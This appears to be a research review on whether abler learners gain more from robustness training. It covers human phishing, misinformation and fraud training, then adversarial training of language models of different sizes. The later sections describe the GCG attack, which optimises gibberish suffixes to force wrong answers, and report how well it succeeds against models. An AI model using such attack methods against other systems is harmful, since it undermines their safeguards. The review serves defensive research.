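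One possible reason is that the training falsely reassured employees. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. This explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the questionnaire. In the same trial, a short warning at the top of the simulated emails cut clicks by almost two thirds. The company did not put warnings on suspicious-looking genuine emails, so employees may have learned to treat a warning as proof that an email was fake, which would exaggerate the benefit.

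A later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), tested which part of embedded training is effective. It sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails each over six weeks. Some employees saw a training page after failing, others got an email warning that another failure would mean mandatory training, and the control group was not told about failures. Among employees who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group entered login details all three times, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who got the warning. These percentages represent only about ten, one and two people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

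People who received the warning also clicked on all three emails less often than people who received training. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a periodic reminder to be careful and that its lessons add little. This may help explain why the trials disagree. A reminder could still have an effect after two weeks, but the eight emails in the company's earlier trial were spread over more than a year.

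Some studies report much larger gains. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) attributes a 52% fall in susceptibility over six to eight months, at an organization with more than 1,300 employees, to simulated emails with immediate feedback. The evidence is a downward trend over the year, and the paper acknowledges that the study did not fully rule out other explanations. For example, new hires made up less than 10% of the workforce at times but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing attempts. Emails also vary so much in how convincing they are that a change in the mix could produce a fall of that size without any learning, which is why Ho and colleagues insist on an untrained control group.

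### Training against misinformation

Research on fake news has gone furthest in separating discernment from distrust. Much of it concerns *Bad News*, a free browser game where players practice the tricks of misinformation, such as impersonating experts or inventing conspiracies. Its designers hope that a weak dose of manipulation, like a vaccine, will build resistance to the real thing. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) tested 196 people on 18 fake headlines before and after they played either *Bad News* or an unrelated game. The *Bad News* players improved significantly more at spotting the manipulation.

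However, general distrust would also raise scores on a test containing only fake headlines. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, participants had also rated three true tweets, which the published report left out. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed that experiment and four other studies with the true items included. They plotted hits against false alarms at every point on the rating scale to measure how well people separate true from false news, regardless of how readily they call news fake. When the true and fake items were comparable, *Bad News* and a similar game did not improve discernment, and players rated all news as less believable.

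Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and short videos both improved discernment, and neither made people more skeptical in general. The blogger Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis.

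An Indian experiment with 1,002 participants found an unusually large gain in discernment from *Bad News*, with an effect size of 0.45. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test on 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the sets for about half of them. In this test, the game had no significant effect on discernment (effect size 0.04) or general skepticism.

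These results are compatible if the true gain is small. Seabrooke and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.30, but several earlier experiments they list found gains between 0.06 and 0.19, which a sample of 150 would usually miss. Pooling 33 experiments can reveal small gains, but it can't correct a flaw many of them share, such as showing everyone the same headlines before and after training. A small improvement in discernment from this kind of training is therefore plausible, though a single player probably wouldn't notice it.

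### The price in false alarms

The value of a small gain depends on how common attacks are. By Levine's percentages, training helps people catch six more of every hundred lies but also leads them to disbelieve two more of every hundred truths. That is a clear improvement in a laboratory test where half the statements are lies. But if only 5% of the 1,000 statements an interviewer hears are lies, training would catch three more lies and lead the interviewer to disbelieve 19 more truths. Training reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than a quarter of the statements are lies, though an airport might accept many false alarms to catch one more smuggler. Seabrooke and colleagues raise the same concern about news, since most people see more true stories than false ones.

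The phishing trials provide less evidence about this drawback because click rates on simulated attacks do not show how often employees ignore or delay a genuine email. The best available evidence is from the company in the 15-month trial, which gave employees a button for reporting suspicious messages. Of 7,191 reported emails that were not part of the exercise, 3,531 were harmless and another 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. These figures combine trained and untrained employees, so they do not show whether training affected the accuracy of reports. False alarms can take little staff time to handle, though. At this company, an automated filter sorted most of the reports, and IT staff had to check only about 1.5 a day by hand.

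## Whether abler people gain more from training

Lie-detection and phishing trials mostly report average gains. An average gain of six more lies caught in every hundred could mean that every trainee improved a little, or that a minority improved a lot and the rest not at all. If the ablest trainees made most of the gains, greater capability would raise the payoff from robustness training, at least for people.

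### Aptitude-treatment interaction

Educational psychologists call this pattern an aptitude-treatment interaction, meaning that how much people gain from the same training depends on what they bring to it. In 1957 Lee Cronbach urged psychologists who ran experiments and those who studied individual differences to work together and look for such interactions. *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Cronbach, 1975) described the field as flourishing.

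Cronbach and his collaborator Richard Snow defined aptitude broadly, as anything about a person that predicts success under a given treatment. Snow (1976) remarks in *Research on Aptitudes* that even height is an aptitude for basketball. General mental ability and prior knowledge are the aptitudes that matter most here.

Preacher and Sterba (2019), in *Aptitude-by-Treatment Interactions in Research on Educational Interventions*, set out the usual test as a regression:

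y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂z + b₃xz + e

Here y is a person's final score, x is their ability, z is 1 for trained people and 0 for untrained people, and e covers everything else. For untrained people the product xz is zero, so their scores rise by b₁ with each unit of ability. Trained people's scores rise by b₁ + b₃. The effect of training on someone of ability x is therefore b₂ + b₃x, which grows by b₃ with each unit of ability. If b₃ is zero, training adds the same amount to everyone's score.

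On a graph, the regression gives one line for trained people (T) and one for untrained people (U). The gap between them is the effect of training.

```
Lines that do not cross          Lines that cross

|                  T             |                  T
|              T                 |              T
|          T                     |  U   U   X   U   U
|      T                         |      T
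|  T                             |  T
|  U   U   U   U   U             |
+---------------------           +---------------------
 ability, low to high             ability, low to high
```

On the left, everyone gains from training and abler people gain more. On the right, abler people gain, but the least able would have done better without the course. Early researchers, including Snow, cared only about crossing lines, as on the right, because these imply that a school should teach abler and less able students differently. Snow later decided that both patterns had the same theoretical implications. The line for untrained people is flat here for simplicity, but it usually slopes upward because abler people tend to do better without training too.

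### Magnification and compensation

Psychologists call the pattern magnification if abler people gain more from training (b₃ is positive) and compensation if weaker people gain more (b₃ is negative). Both are plausible because abler people may be quicker to pick up and refine a strategy, while weaker people have more room to improve.

Ability predicts how well people do in training. Snow cites considerable evidence that general mental tests measure the ability to learn from conventional teaching. Snow (1980), in *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods*, adds that ability matters more when teaching makes heavy demands on the learner's information processing, and less when teachers reduce them. But if an employer trains all its recruits and finds that the brightest get the best marks, it has estimated only b₁ + b₃. It needs an untrained group to isolate b₃, the extra gain that abler people get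 from training.

Trials with a comparison group have had mixed results. Preacher and Sterba comment on seven randomized trials of reading and mathematics teaching for young children. In one, children with larger vocabularies gained more from the extra teaching. In two others, the children with the lowest starting scores gained most, and in a fourth the teaching worked about equally well for everyone.

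After reviewing the older research, Cronbach and Snow concluded that such interactions clearly exist, but that few were well understood and none was ready for use in classrooms. A study by Peterson that Snow describes helps explain why. One teacher taught the same two-week unit to four high school classes, varying how much structure and student participation each class got. Teaching with little of either was worst for students who were low in both ability and anxiety or high in both, and best for students who were high in one and low in the other. But because only one class got each kind of teaching, a difference between the classes themselves could be mistaken for an effect of the method.

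A similar problem undermined a well-known result from 1941, when Anderson reported that arithmetic drill suited able pupils and teaching for meaning suited weaker ones. According to Preacher and Sterba, Cronbach and Webb reanalyzed the data in 1975 and found no significant interaction between ability and teaching method within classrooms. There were too few classrooms to estimate an interaction at the classroom level.

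There is evidence both that abler people gain more from cognitive training (exercises for skills such as memory and attention) and that they gain less. Traut, Guild and Munakata (2021) suggest in *Why Does Cognitive Training Yield Inconsistent Benefits?* that the result may depend on the skill and on whether the training teaches a strategy or exercises the underlying mental process.

Compensation is also easy to find by mistake. Researchers often subtract the score before training from the score after it, then check whether people who started lower gained more. But someone who had a bad day at the first test will start low and improve at the second without learning anything, and someone who guessed luckily at the first will start high and then decline. Suppose that a course has no effect, that scores are equally spread out at both tests, and that the two sets of scores correlate at r. The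 correlation between starting score and gain is then −√((1 − r)/2). If r is 0.8, which is good for a psychological test, this correlation is −0.32, and if r is 0.5 it is −0.5. *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable* states its conclusion about this literature in its title.

Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping people on something other than their starting score. *Effects of executive function training on balance and auditory-cognitive dual-task performance* reports that training improved balance only among the older participants, and that older adults with hearing loss and poorer cognition made most of the gains on a listening task. That looks more like real compensation, although age and hearing are only loosely related to ability. Including an untrained group also helps, because luck at the first test affects trained and untrained people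 alike, so it drops out of b₃.

### Expertise reversal

Prior knowledge can determine which kind of training helps people. Strong guidance reduces the load on a beginner's working memory, but Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that the same guidance may stop helping more knowledgeable learners and can even hold them back. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

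A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod covered 60 studies of the expertise reversal effect, with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (an effect size of 0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less (−0.428). The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

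These studies compare two ways of teaching, so they do not show whether experts or beginners gain more from being taught at all. They suggest that the result of an experiment with a single course depends as much on the course as on the learners. A half-hour introduction to fake invoices would probably help a trainee auditor more than a fraud examiner, which would look like compensation. A seminar on disputed cases might help the examiner more, and researchers would report magnification.

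### Lie-detection training

In Driskell's meta-analysis of 16 lie-detection studies, the effect of training varied with the trainees' expertise. This is weak evidence about ability, because an experienced interrogator is not necessarily cleverer than a student. The comparison is also probably between studies, so experts and novices may have taken different courses and watched different recordings. The effect also varied with the type and content of the training and the kind of lie, and 16 studies are too few to separate these four influences.

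Older adults may be a useful test because they are worse than young adults at detecting lies. Stanley and Webster (2019), in *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, randomly assigned 148 people aged 60 to 87 to spend about 75 minutes learning facial cues to lying, learning verbal cues, or doing puzzles and questionnaires. Both courses improved the skill they taught, with recognition of fleeting facial expressions rising from 39% to 52% and correct sorting of verbal cues from 46% to 78%.

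Neither course improved lie detection. Accuracy in the facial group fell from 64% to 52%, while accuracy in the puzzle group rose from 51% to 58%. The verbal group's accuracy, which started between the other two, did not change significantly.

Stanley and Webster suggest that older people may do best when they practice and follow their instincts. Chance explains the pattern at least as well. The facial group started well ahead despite random assignment, and each person's accuracy was based on ten videos at most, so much of that lead was probably luck that did not last. The analysis also left out 13 people whose recognition of cues had not improved, 12 of them from the facial group, so the groups were no longer strictly random. The results are therefore very weak evidence that training compensates for lower ability, even though the three groups fit that pattern neatly when ordered by starting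 score.

The trial compared kinds of training, not abler and less able participants. Age is also a poor stand-in for ability, because older people's trouble detecting lies seems to come largely from trouble reading facial expressions.

### Fraud education by ability

The best evidence on people comes from a trial of investment-fraud education, reported in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021). The trial included 1,976 members of a nationally representative panel of US adults. One group watched a three-minute video about fraudsters' techniques, such as promising huge returns or claiming that an offer is about to run out. Another read the same information as text, and a control group got neither. Three months later, half of the people in the first two groups received the version they had not yet seen, as a reminder.

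Participants rated how likely they would be to invest in various opportunities, from 1 to 10. Some were adapted from real frauds, and others came from a large brokerage firm. Immediately after the lesson, willingness to invest in the frauds averaged 3.0 in the text group, 3.2 in the video group and 5.4 in the control group. Willingness to invest in the legitimate fund fell much less. After six months, the benefit had disappeared for people who had only one lesson. Those who got the reminder still rated the frauds lower than the control group did (5.2 against 5.8) and rated the legitimate funds about the same.

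The panel had already measured members' cognitive ability with 45 questions on numeracy, vocabulary and verbal analogies. This separate test avoids the trap of judging ability by the starting score. Burke and colleagues put ability, training and their product into a regression like the one above. For people who got the reminder, and taking the control group's average of 5.8 as the baseline, their estimates give:

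willingness to invest in frauds = 5.8 + 0.129x − 0.554z − 0.366xz

Ability (x) is in standard deviations from the average, and z is 1 for people assigned to the reminder. Because a lower score is better here, a negative product term means magnification. The equation predicts these scores:

| Cognitive ability | Control group | Lesson and reminder | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 5.67 | 5.48 | 0.19 |
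| Average | 5.80 | 5.25 | 0.55 |
| One standard deviation above average | 5.93 | 5.01 | 0.92 |

More able people gained almost five times as much from training as less able people. They started no better and finished ahead, so the result does not depend on how the payoff is measured.

The control group's results are also consistent with ability alone giving little protection. Abler people in that group were slightly more willing to invest in the frauds, though the difference could easily be chance. They also thought they were significantly less likely to lose money on the frauds. People with more financial literacy, measured with 14 questions, were significantly more willing to invest. However, Burke and colleagues adjusted for education, and people with a college degree were about 0.3 points less willing to invest. The estimates may therefore leave out some protection that ability provides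 through schooling.

One reason for caution about the main result is that the abstract of the trial's advance registration, *Educational Interventions to Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (Burke and Perez-Arce, 2019), lists a comparison by age group but doesn't mention ability. Researchers who can choose among many traits will sometimes find an interaction by luck. But Burke and colleagues estimated twelve product terms for the text and the reminder, covering both traits and three outcomes. All twelve were in the direction of magnification, and ten were significant at the 5% level. The outcomes overlap, as ability and financial literacy presumably do, so these are far fewer than twelve independent confirmations.

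A more serious gap is that they broke down the results by ability only for the fraudulent pitches. On average the reminder did not put people off legitimate funds, but it might have made the most able warier of everything without doing the same to the least able. The comparisons by ability also come only from the six-month survey, so the most able may have learned more from the lesson, or they may have learned about as much as everyone else and forgotten less.

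Text alone may even have harmed the least able people. Six months after reading it, those in the bottom third for ability put the chance of losing money on the frauds about 6 percentage points lower than similar people in the control group did. Their willingness to invest hardly changed, and the equivalent result for financial literacy was not significant, so this could be due to chance.

The video showed no significant interaction, and Burke and colleagues suggest that abler people are better equipped to process written information. That would fit Snow's finding that ability matters more when lessons are demanding. But the evidence that the formats differ is weak. On willingness to invest, the video's interaction term had the same sign as the text's and was half the size, and its margin of error included the text's estimate.

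### Why the question is hard to settle

Floors and ceilings in a test can produce either magnification or compensation. Suppose a course multiplies everyone's odds of passing a fraud test by 2.7. Someone with a 5% chance of passing rises to about 12%, someone at 38% rises to about 62%, and someone at 88% rises to about 95%. In percentage points, a study of weak and middling trainees would show magnification, and a study of middling and strong ones would show compensation, even though the course multiplied everyone's odds by the same amount. Preacher and Sterba expect curves like this to be typical, yet six of the seven trials they discuss restricted the range of children's starting scores. Floors and ceilings probably did not distort the fraud trial much, because its average scores were near the middle of a ten-point scale.

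The timing of a test can also mislead. Preacher and Sterba note that all learners may eventually reach the same level at different speeds. A test in the middle of the course would then show the ablest gaining most, and a test at the end would show everyone at the same level. In that case, abler trainees would need less training to reach a given resistance, but the others would catch up with enough training.

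Even with a good test at the right time, researchers need far more people to detect an interaction between ability and training than an average effect. Suppose that N people take part, half of them trained, and that their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average training effect, which measures its uncertainty, is 2σ/√N. To compare the abler half with the less able half, researchers estimate the effect separately in each group of N/2 people and take the difference, which has a standard error of 4σ/√N, twice as large. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many, so if 100 people are enough to detect the average effect, detecting this difference takes 1,600.

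In the fraud trial, the reminder lowered willingness to invest in frauds by 0.74 points for the top two thirds of participants by ability and by 0.20 for the bottom third. The difference between the two falls is 0.53, which is just short of the usual threshold for significance. Its standard error is about 0.28, compared with a standard error of 0.13 for the average effect. Only the larger fall was significant on its own, but that doesn't show that the reminder worked for one group and not the other. The regression that used everyone's exact ability score gave a much clearer result, because sorting people into two groups throws information away.

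A small study that finds no interaction is therefore very weak evidence that none exists. Preacher and Sterba complain that researchers often plan their sample for the average effect, look for interactions afterwards, and conclude from finding none that the teaching suited everyone. They recommend equivalence testing for showing that an interaction is negligible. Researchers set a range of differences too small to matter beforehand, then check whether the whole margin of error falls inside it. A large sample makes this easier to show, whereas the usual test is more likely to "find" no difference when the sample is small.

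Burke and colleagues' trial appears to be the only one to test whether gains from training against deception vary with measured general ability. For lie detection, phishing and auditing, nobody seems to have measured people's ability, randomly assigned them to training or no training, and compared the gains. Phishing trials seem the obvious place to start, since employers can enroll thousands of people at little cost, but even those may be too small to detect a difference. In the trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, the estimated effect of training was about four standard errors from zero. If the researchers had split the staff into an abler and a less able half, the difference in gain would have had to be about as large as the average gain to reach significance.

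## Adversarial training across model sizes

Language models are much easier to use than people for testing whether more capable learners gain more from training. Researchers can keep a copy of each model without that training as a control, and repeat the experiment with new random seeds instead of recruiting thousands of volunteers.

Howe and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments of this kind and published them in stages. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając et al., 2024) previewed results for models of up to about a billion parameters. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2024) extended the work to larger models and more tasks, and the 2025 paper added a second model family.

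### Models, tasks and attacks

The Pythia models in these experiments have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models have between 0.5 billion and 7 billion, except for a 14-billion-parameter model used for the task with open-ended harmful requests. For the other tasks, the researchers replaced each model's final layer with one that chooses between two answers, then trained the model on the task.

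The models had to say whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. In two other tasks, they had to pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. Before any attack, no model reached 75% accuracy on these two tasks, while every model scored above 85% on the other four.

The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens of gibberish to the end of the text, then changes them one at a time to push the model toward the wrong answer. It uses the model's internal calculations to find these changes, so an attacker needs a copy of the model. Each change is an iteration, and the number of iterations measures the strength of the attack.

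### The training loop

Each model first learned its task in the ordinary way. Howe and colleagues then repeated the following round:

1. Attack 200 examples from the ordinary training set, keeping the correct answer for each.
2. Add the attacked examples to a pool, which grows by 200 every round.
3. Draw 1,000 examples to train on, up to 800 from the pool and the rest from a fixed set of 20,000 clean ones.
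4. Train the model on this mixture and save a copy for later testing.

| Round | Attacked examples in the pool | Attacked examples trained on | Clean examples trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 60 | 12,000 | 800 | 200 |

From the fifth round, the pool holds more examples than the model trains on in a round. The researchers gave higher ranks to newer examples and to those the model handled badly, and sampled higher-ranked examples more often. An example was half as likely to be drawn as one about 140 places above it.

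A model that has trained for several rounds is hard to fool, so the attack has to get stronger to keep finding failures. The number of GCG iterations rose steadily from 8 in the first round to 64 in the last. To test the results, the researchers attacked 500 separate examples with up to 128 iterations.

A round of adversarial training takes more computation on a larger model. To use similar amounts of computation at every size, the researchers trained the smallest models for 60 rounds, a model with a billion parameters for eight, and the largest for five.

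Comparing models after the same number of rounds is misleading under this schedule because the larger models have trained against stronger attacks. By their fifth round, the smallest models have trained against attacks of at most 13 iterations, a billion-parameter model against 43 and the largest against 64. In the preview, Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same attack strength and number of rounds at every size. Larger models still improved faster, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

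### What size does without adversarial training

The effect of size alone depends heavily on the task. Ten iterations of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost all the film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, though, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. With enough iterations, attack success approached 100% for models of every size.

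In the preview, two models could also differ in robustness by chance, because they started from slightly different saved copies of the same pretrained model or were fine-tuned with different random seeds. These differences could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold.

More recent work on other models is also discouraging. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score other models' answers, at three sizes: 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and an attack that inserts sentences into the text succeeded more often against larger models.

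The effect of model size also depends on the kind of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 chat models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger ones resisted GCG much better, but they were nearly as vulnerable as the smallest to jailbreaks that need little computation. Greater size may increase the computation needed to find a weakness, but it may not remove the weaknesses attackers already know.

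### What adversarial training adds

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In the 2024 paper, before adversarial training, a 12-iteration attack fooled all but one of the spam classifiers more than half the time, and the smallest three more than 75% of the time. After five rounds of training, the attack fooled every model less than 10% of the time, and the largest three no more than 1%. In the 2025 paper, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds on several tasks.

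A rate of 1% on 500 test emails is about five emails, so the results can't reliably rank the largest models against each other. The models kept or improved their accuracy on ordinary text, so their robustness didn't come from giving every email the same label.

Adversarial training also took much less compute than making the model larger. On film reviews, making the model about 1,500 times larger cut the success of a ten-iteration attack from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training cut the success of a 128-iteration attack from 95% to 2%, with less than 2% of the pretraining compute.

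Larger models need fewer rounds, but training them does not take less compute. Howe and colleagues estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the same examples require ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger. Timings in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) fit this estimate. One form of adversarial training took about 0.10 seconds per example on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.22 seconds on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion.

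Canale reanalyzed the spam results for Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. He estimates that a model ten times larger needs about 2.6 times fewer training examples to reduce attack success to 10%, but about four times as much computation.

### Whether larger models gain more

People often summarize these experiments as showing that larger models gain more from adversarial training. This summary probably comes from the preview, in which larger models learned faster and, after 30 rounds, leveled off at lower attack success rates. But according to the preview, larger models also need proportionally more compute to train, so smaller ones might catch up on the same compute budget.

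In the later papers, small models trained for longer than large ones. The large models kept their initial advantage but did not increase it. Yet the 2025 paper concludes that adversarial training becomes more effective as models grow. The apparent conflict comes from measuring the payoff in different ways.

The advantage is steady on the log-odds scale, where models of all sizes improve at similar rates for the same share of pretraining compute spent on adversarial training. Since all the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, a round of adversarial training against equally strong attacks uses the same share of each model's pretraining compute.

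Larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training if their odds of being successfully attacked stay lower by a constant factor. As an invented example, suppose each round cuts these odds threefold for both a small and a large model, and attacks initially succeed 90% of the time against the small model and 50% of the time against the large one.

| Rounds of training | Attack success, small model | Attack success, large model |
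|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 10% | 1.2% |

The large model reaches 10% after two rounds and the small one after four, although each round helped both equally when measured by odds. The large model needs fewer rounds entirely because of its head start, so the difference doesn't show that it gained more from training. As in the earlier worked example, the small model gains more in percentage points and the large one gains more as a ratio.

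The conclusion that training becomes more effective with size is about how much an attacker must spend. Howe and colleagues model attack success as

log₁₀(odds of success) = a · log₁₀(attack compute) + b

The exponent a measures how fast an attacker's odds of success grow with compute. If adversarial training cuts those odds tenfold, the attacker needs 10^(1/a) times as much compute to restore them, which is 10 times as much if a is 1 and 100 times as much if a is 0.5. On most tasks, a was smaller for larger models even before adversarial training, so the same reduction in the odds can take far more compute to undo on a large model.

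The 2024 paper supports this reading because attacks on larger adversarially trained models took more compute, even as a share of the developer's pretraining compute. This helps defenders, but attackers who increased their compute still outpaced the defense at every model size that Howe and colleagues studied in 2025.

Larger models end up more robust and reach a given target in fewer rounds. But measured by the odds, they gain about as much as small models, and according to the 2024 paper, adversarial training narrowed the gap between them. Larger models do gain more if the payoff is measured as a ratio or by the attacker's cost. They may also gain more against modified attacks that the models did not train on, since larger models improved faster against these.

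The adversarially trained models in the 2024 paper also had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the gains might not stay equal in much larger ones. The Qwen2.5 results already look a little different, with a smaller initial gap between sizes.

### Why extra capacity might help

Researchers first studied the value of capacity (the size of a network, and so the complexity of what it can learn) in models that classify images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues describe adversarial training as two nested problems:

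min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, an attacker looks for the small change δ to an image x that most increases the loss L, a penalty for failing to give the correct label y. In the outer problem, the developer adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimize that worst-case loss.

Madry and colleagues found that adversarial training gave better results as they enlarged the network. Small networks trained against a strong attack either failed to learn anything useful or lost accuracy on ordinary images while gaining only a little robustness. A simple boundary may separate two groups of points, but keeping a safe distance from every point may require a more complex boundary, which takes more parameters.

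This suggests that adversarial training doesn't work at all below some model size. Even the smallest Pythia model was apparently above that threshold for spam, since five rounds of training brought the attack success rate against it below 10%. Larger models might have a greater advantage on harder tasks, where the threshold is presumably higher.

Robust learning can also require more data than ordinary learning. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a simple problem with two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions. With the right amount of noise, one example is enough to classify new points accurately. If an attacker can shift every coordinate slightly, the number of examples needed grows roughly as √d, which is 100 when d is 10,000. Small errors in the learned classifier barely matter on ordinary points, but the attacker can exploit all of them at once.

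This result can't explain the initial advantage of the larger Pythia models, because every size learned from the same text. But it suggests that a developer who enlarges a model without adding data may see less benefit.

In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke linked a model's number of parameters to its smoothness. Small changes to a smooth model's input cause only small changes to its output, which limits what an attacker can achieve with them. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples of d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, it has partly memorized them, and under fairly general conditions its steepest slope must be at least about √(nd/p). Fitting the examples smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, although about n are enough to fit them at all.

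Under the universal law of robustness, a model needs about 60,000 parameters to fit 60,000 images of 784 pixels, and about 47 million to fit them smoothly. These figures are rough because the law ignores constants and real images probably vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

The law shows that a small model cannot be both smooth and a close fit to its training data, but it doesn't guarantee that a large model will be smooth. Ordinary training may never find a smooth solution, which leaves a role for adversarial training. The law also applies poorly to language models. A Pythia model with 12 billion parameters can't memorize the 300 billion tokens it trained on, so it doesn't meet the law's assumption of a close fit. The law applies to a model fine-tuned on 20,000 emails only by analogy.

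*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) offers a theory specific to language models. It predicts that when models learn a task from examples in the prompt, larger ones can tolerate more tampering with the prompt. Tests on 21 models fit this only loosely. Models that got fewer than 70% of answers right without an attack had almost no robustness, whatever their size. Among Qwen2.5 models, robustness rose most between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the 3-billion model did slightly better than the 7-billion one. Robustness therefore seems to require a minimum level of competence rather than grow steadily with size.

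### What happened with image models

Madry and colleagues found that larger image models resisted simple attacks better, even without adversarial training. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that this protection depended on the attack. Wider networks better resisted attacks that follow the gradient (how the error responds to small changes in the image), because their gradients were smaller. They were more vulnerable to an attack that searches for a damaging change in another way.

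Studies reviewed by Howe and colleagues found that deeper networks, wider networks and extra unlabeled images all improved robustness. Later studies of how fast robustness improves concluded that scale alone would be too slow to solve the problem. According to the review in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rises with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%. This is partly because some of the attacked images fool people too, and their original labels no longer match what the pictures show.

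Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Attack success fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in data. Larger models tended to be trained on more data (the correlation was 0.59), so these simple trends partly measure the same thing. The trends also can't continue indefinitely. The most robust model failed on 10.3% of attacked images, so another tenfold increase in size would imply a failure rate below zero.

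Some models were far more or less robust than the size of their training data would suggest. Several trained on enormous sets of web images were less robust than models trained on smaller but carefully chosen datasets. The study also used fairly mild attacks, such as geometric masks, altered styles and blurred or corrupted images, which the researchers did not tailor to each model.

Targeted training made a larger difference to a model of fixed size. The researchers trained ResNet50, an older and fairly small network, on images partly covered by geometric masks, then compared it with four other models and six people on a ten-way classification task. The people stayed above 93% accuracy even with the heaviest masks. The trained ResNet50 classified masked images much better than it had before, while the other models' accuracy often dropped sharply with even light masks. But ResNet50 had trained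 on similar masks, and its robustness did not carry over to masks in unfamiliar colors.

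## How the cost of robustness training grows with model size

Larger Pythia models need fewer rounds of adversarial training, but each round takes more computation. The total computation needed to reach a fixed safety target depends on both effects and grows as N^α, where N is model size. The exponent α is about 1 if models of every size need the same number of training examples, and it falls below 1 only if larger models need fewer.

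If the compute used for robustness training grows with an exponent below 1, it takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to N. Canale points out that if the budget grows as N^β, the exponent must be below β for the share to shrink. For Pythia's pretraining compute, β is 1. If a developer increases the training data along with the parameters, β is about 2, so robustness training would take a shrinking share even if its compute grew as N^1.5.

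### Adversarial training on Pythia

The only direct estimates come from Canale's single-author preprint of October 2026. He used Howe and colleagues' released results for eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. He preregistered the analysis, fixing his method and decision rule before looking at the outcomes.

Canale defined the cost of a run as all the computation spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until a 128-iteration GCG attack succeeded no more than 10% of the time. The rate had to stay that low at the next test, and accuracy on ordinary text had to stay within two points of its starting value. Howe and colleagues tested the models only every few rounds, so each cost is known only as a range, and Canale fitted his exponents to those ranges. The last column below is calculated from his exponents.

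| Task | Cost exponent | 95% interval | Cost of hardening a model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 16 times as much |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 5 times as much |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 6 times as much |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 10 times as much |

On spam, the main task, robustness training for a model 100 times larger could take 7 to 36 times as much compute. Since pretraining would take 100 times as much, robustness training compute as a share of pretraining compute would fall to about a sixth of its former level. In the data, that share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

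That starting level matters as much as the exponent. Even if α rose to 1.2 beyond the largest model, hardening a model a thousand times its size would take only about 0.12% of the bigger model's pretraining compute.

Canale counted a result as favorable to larger models only if its whole interval, widened to allow for running eight analyses, lay below 0.9. Three tasks met this criterion. Word length was undetermined because its widened interval reached 0.93.

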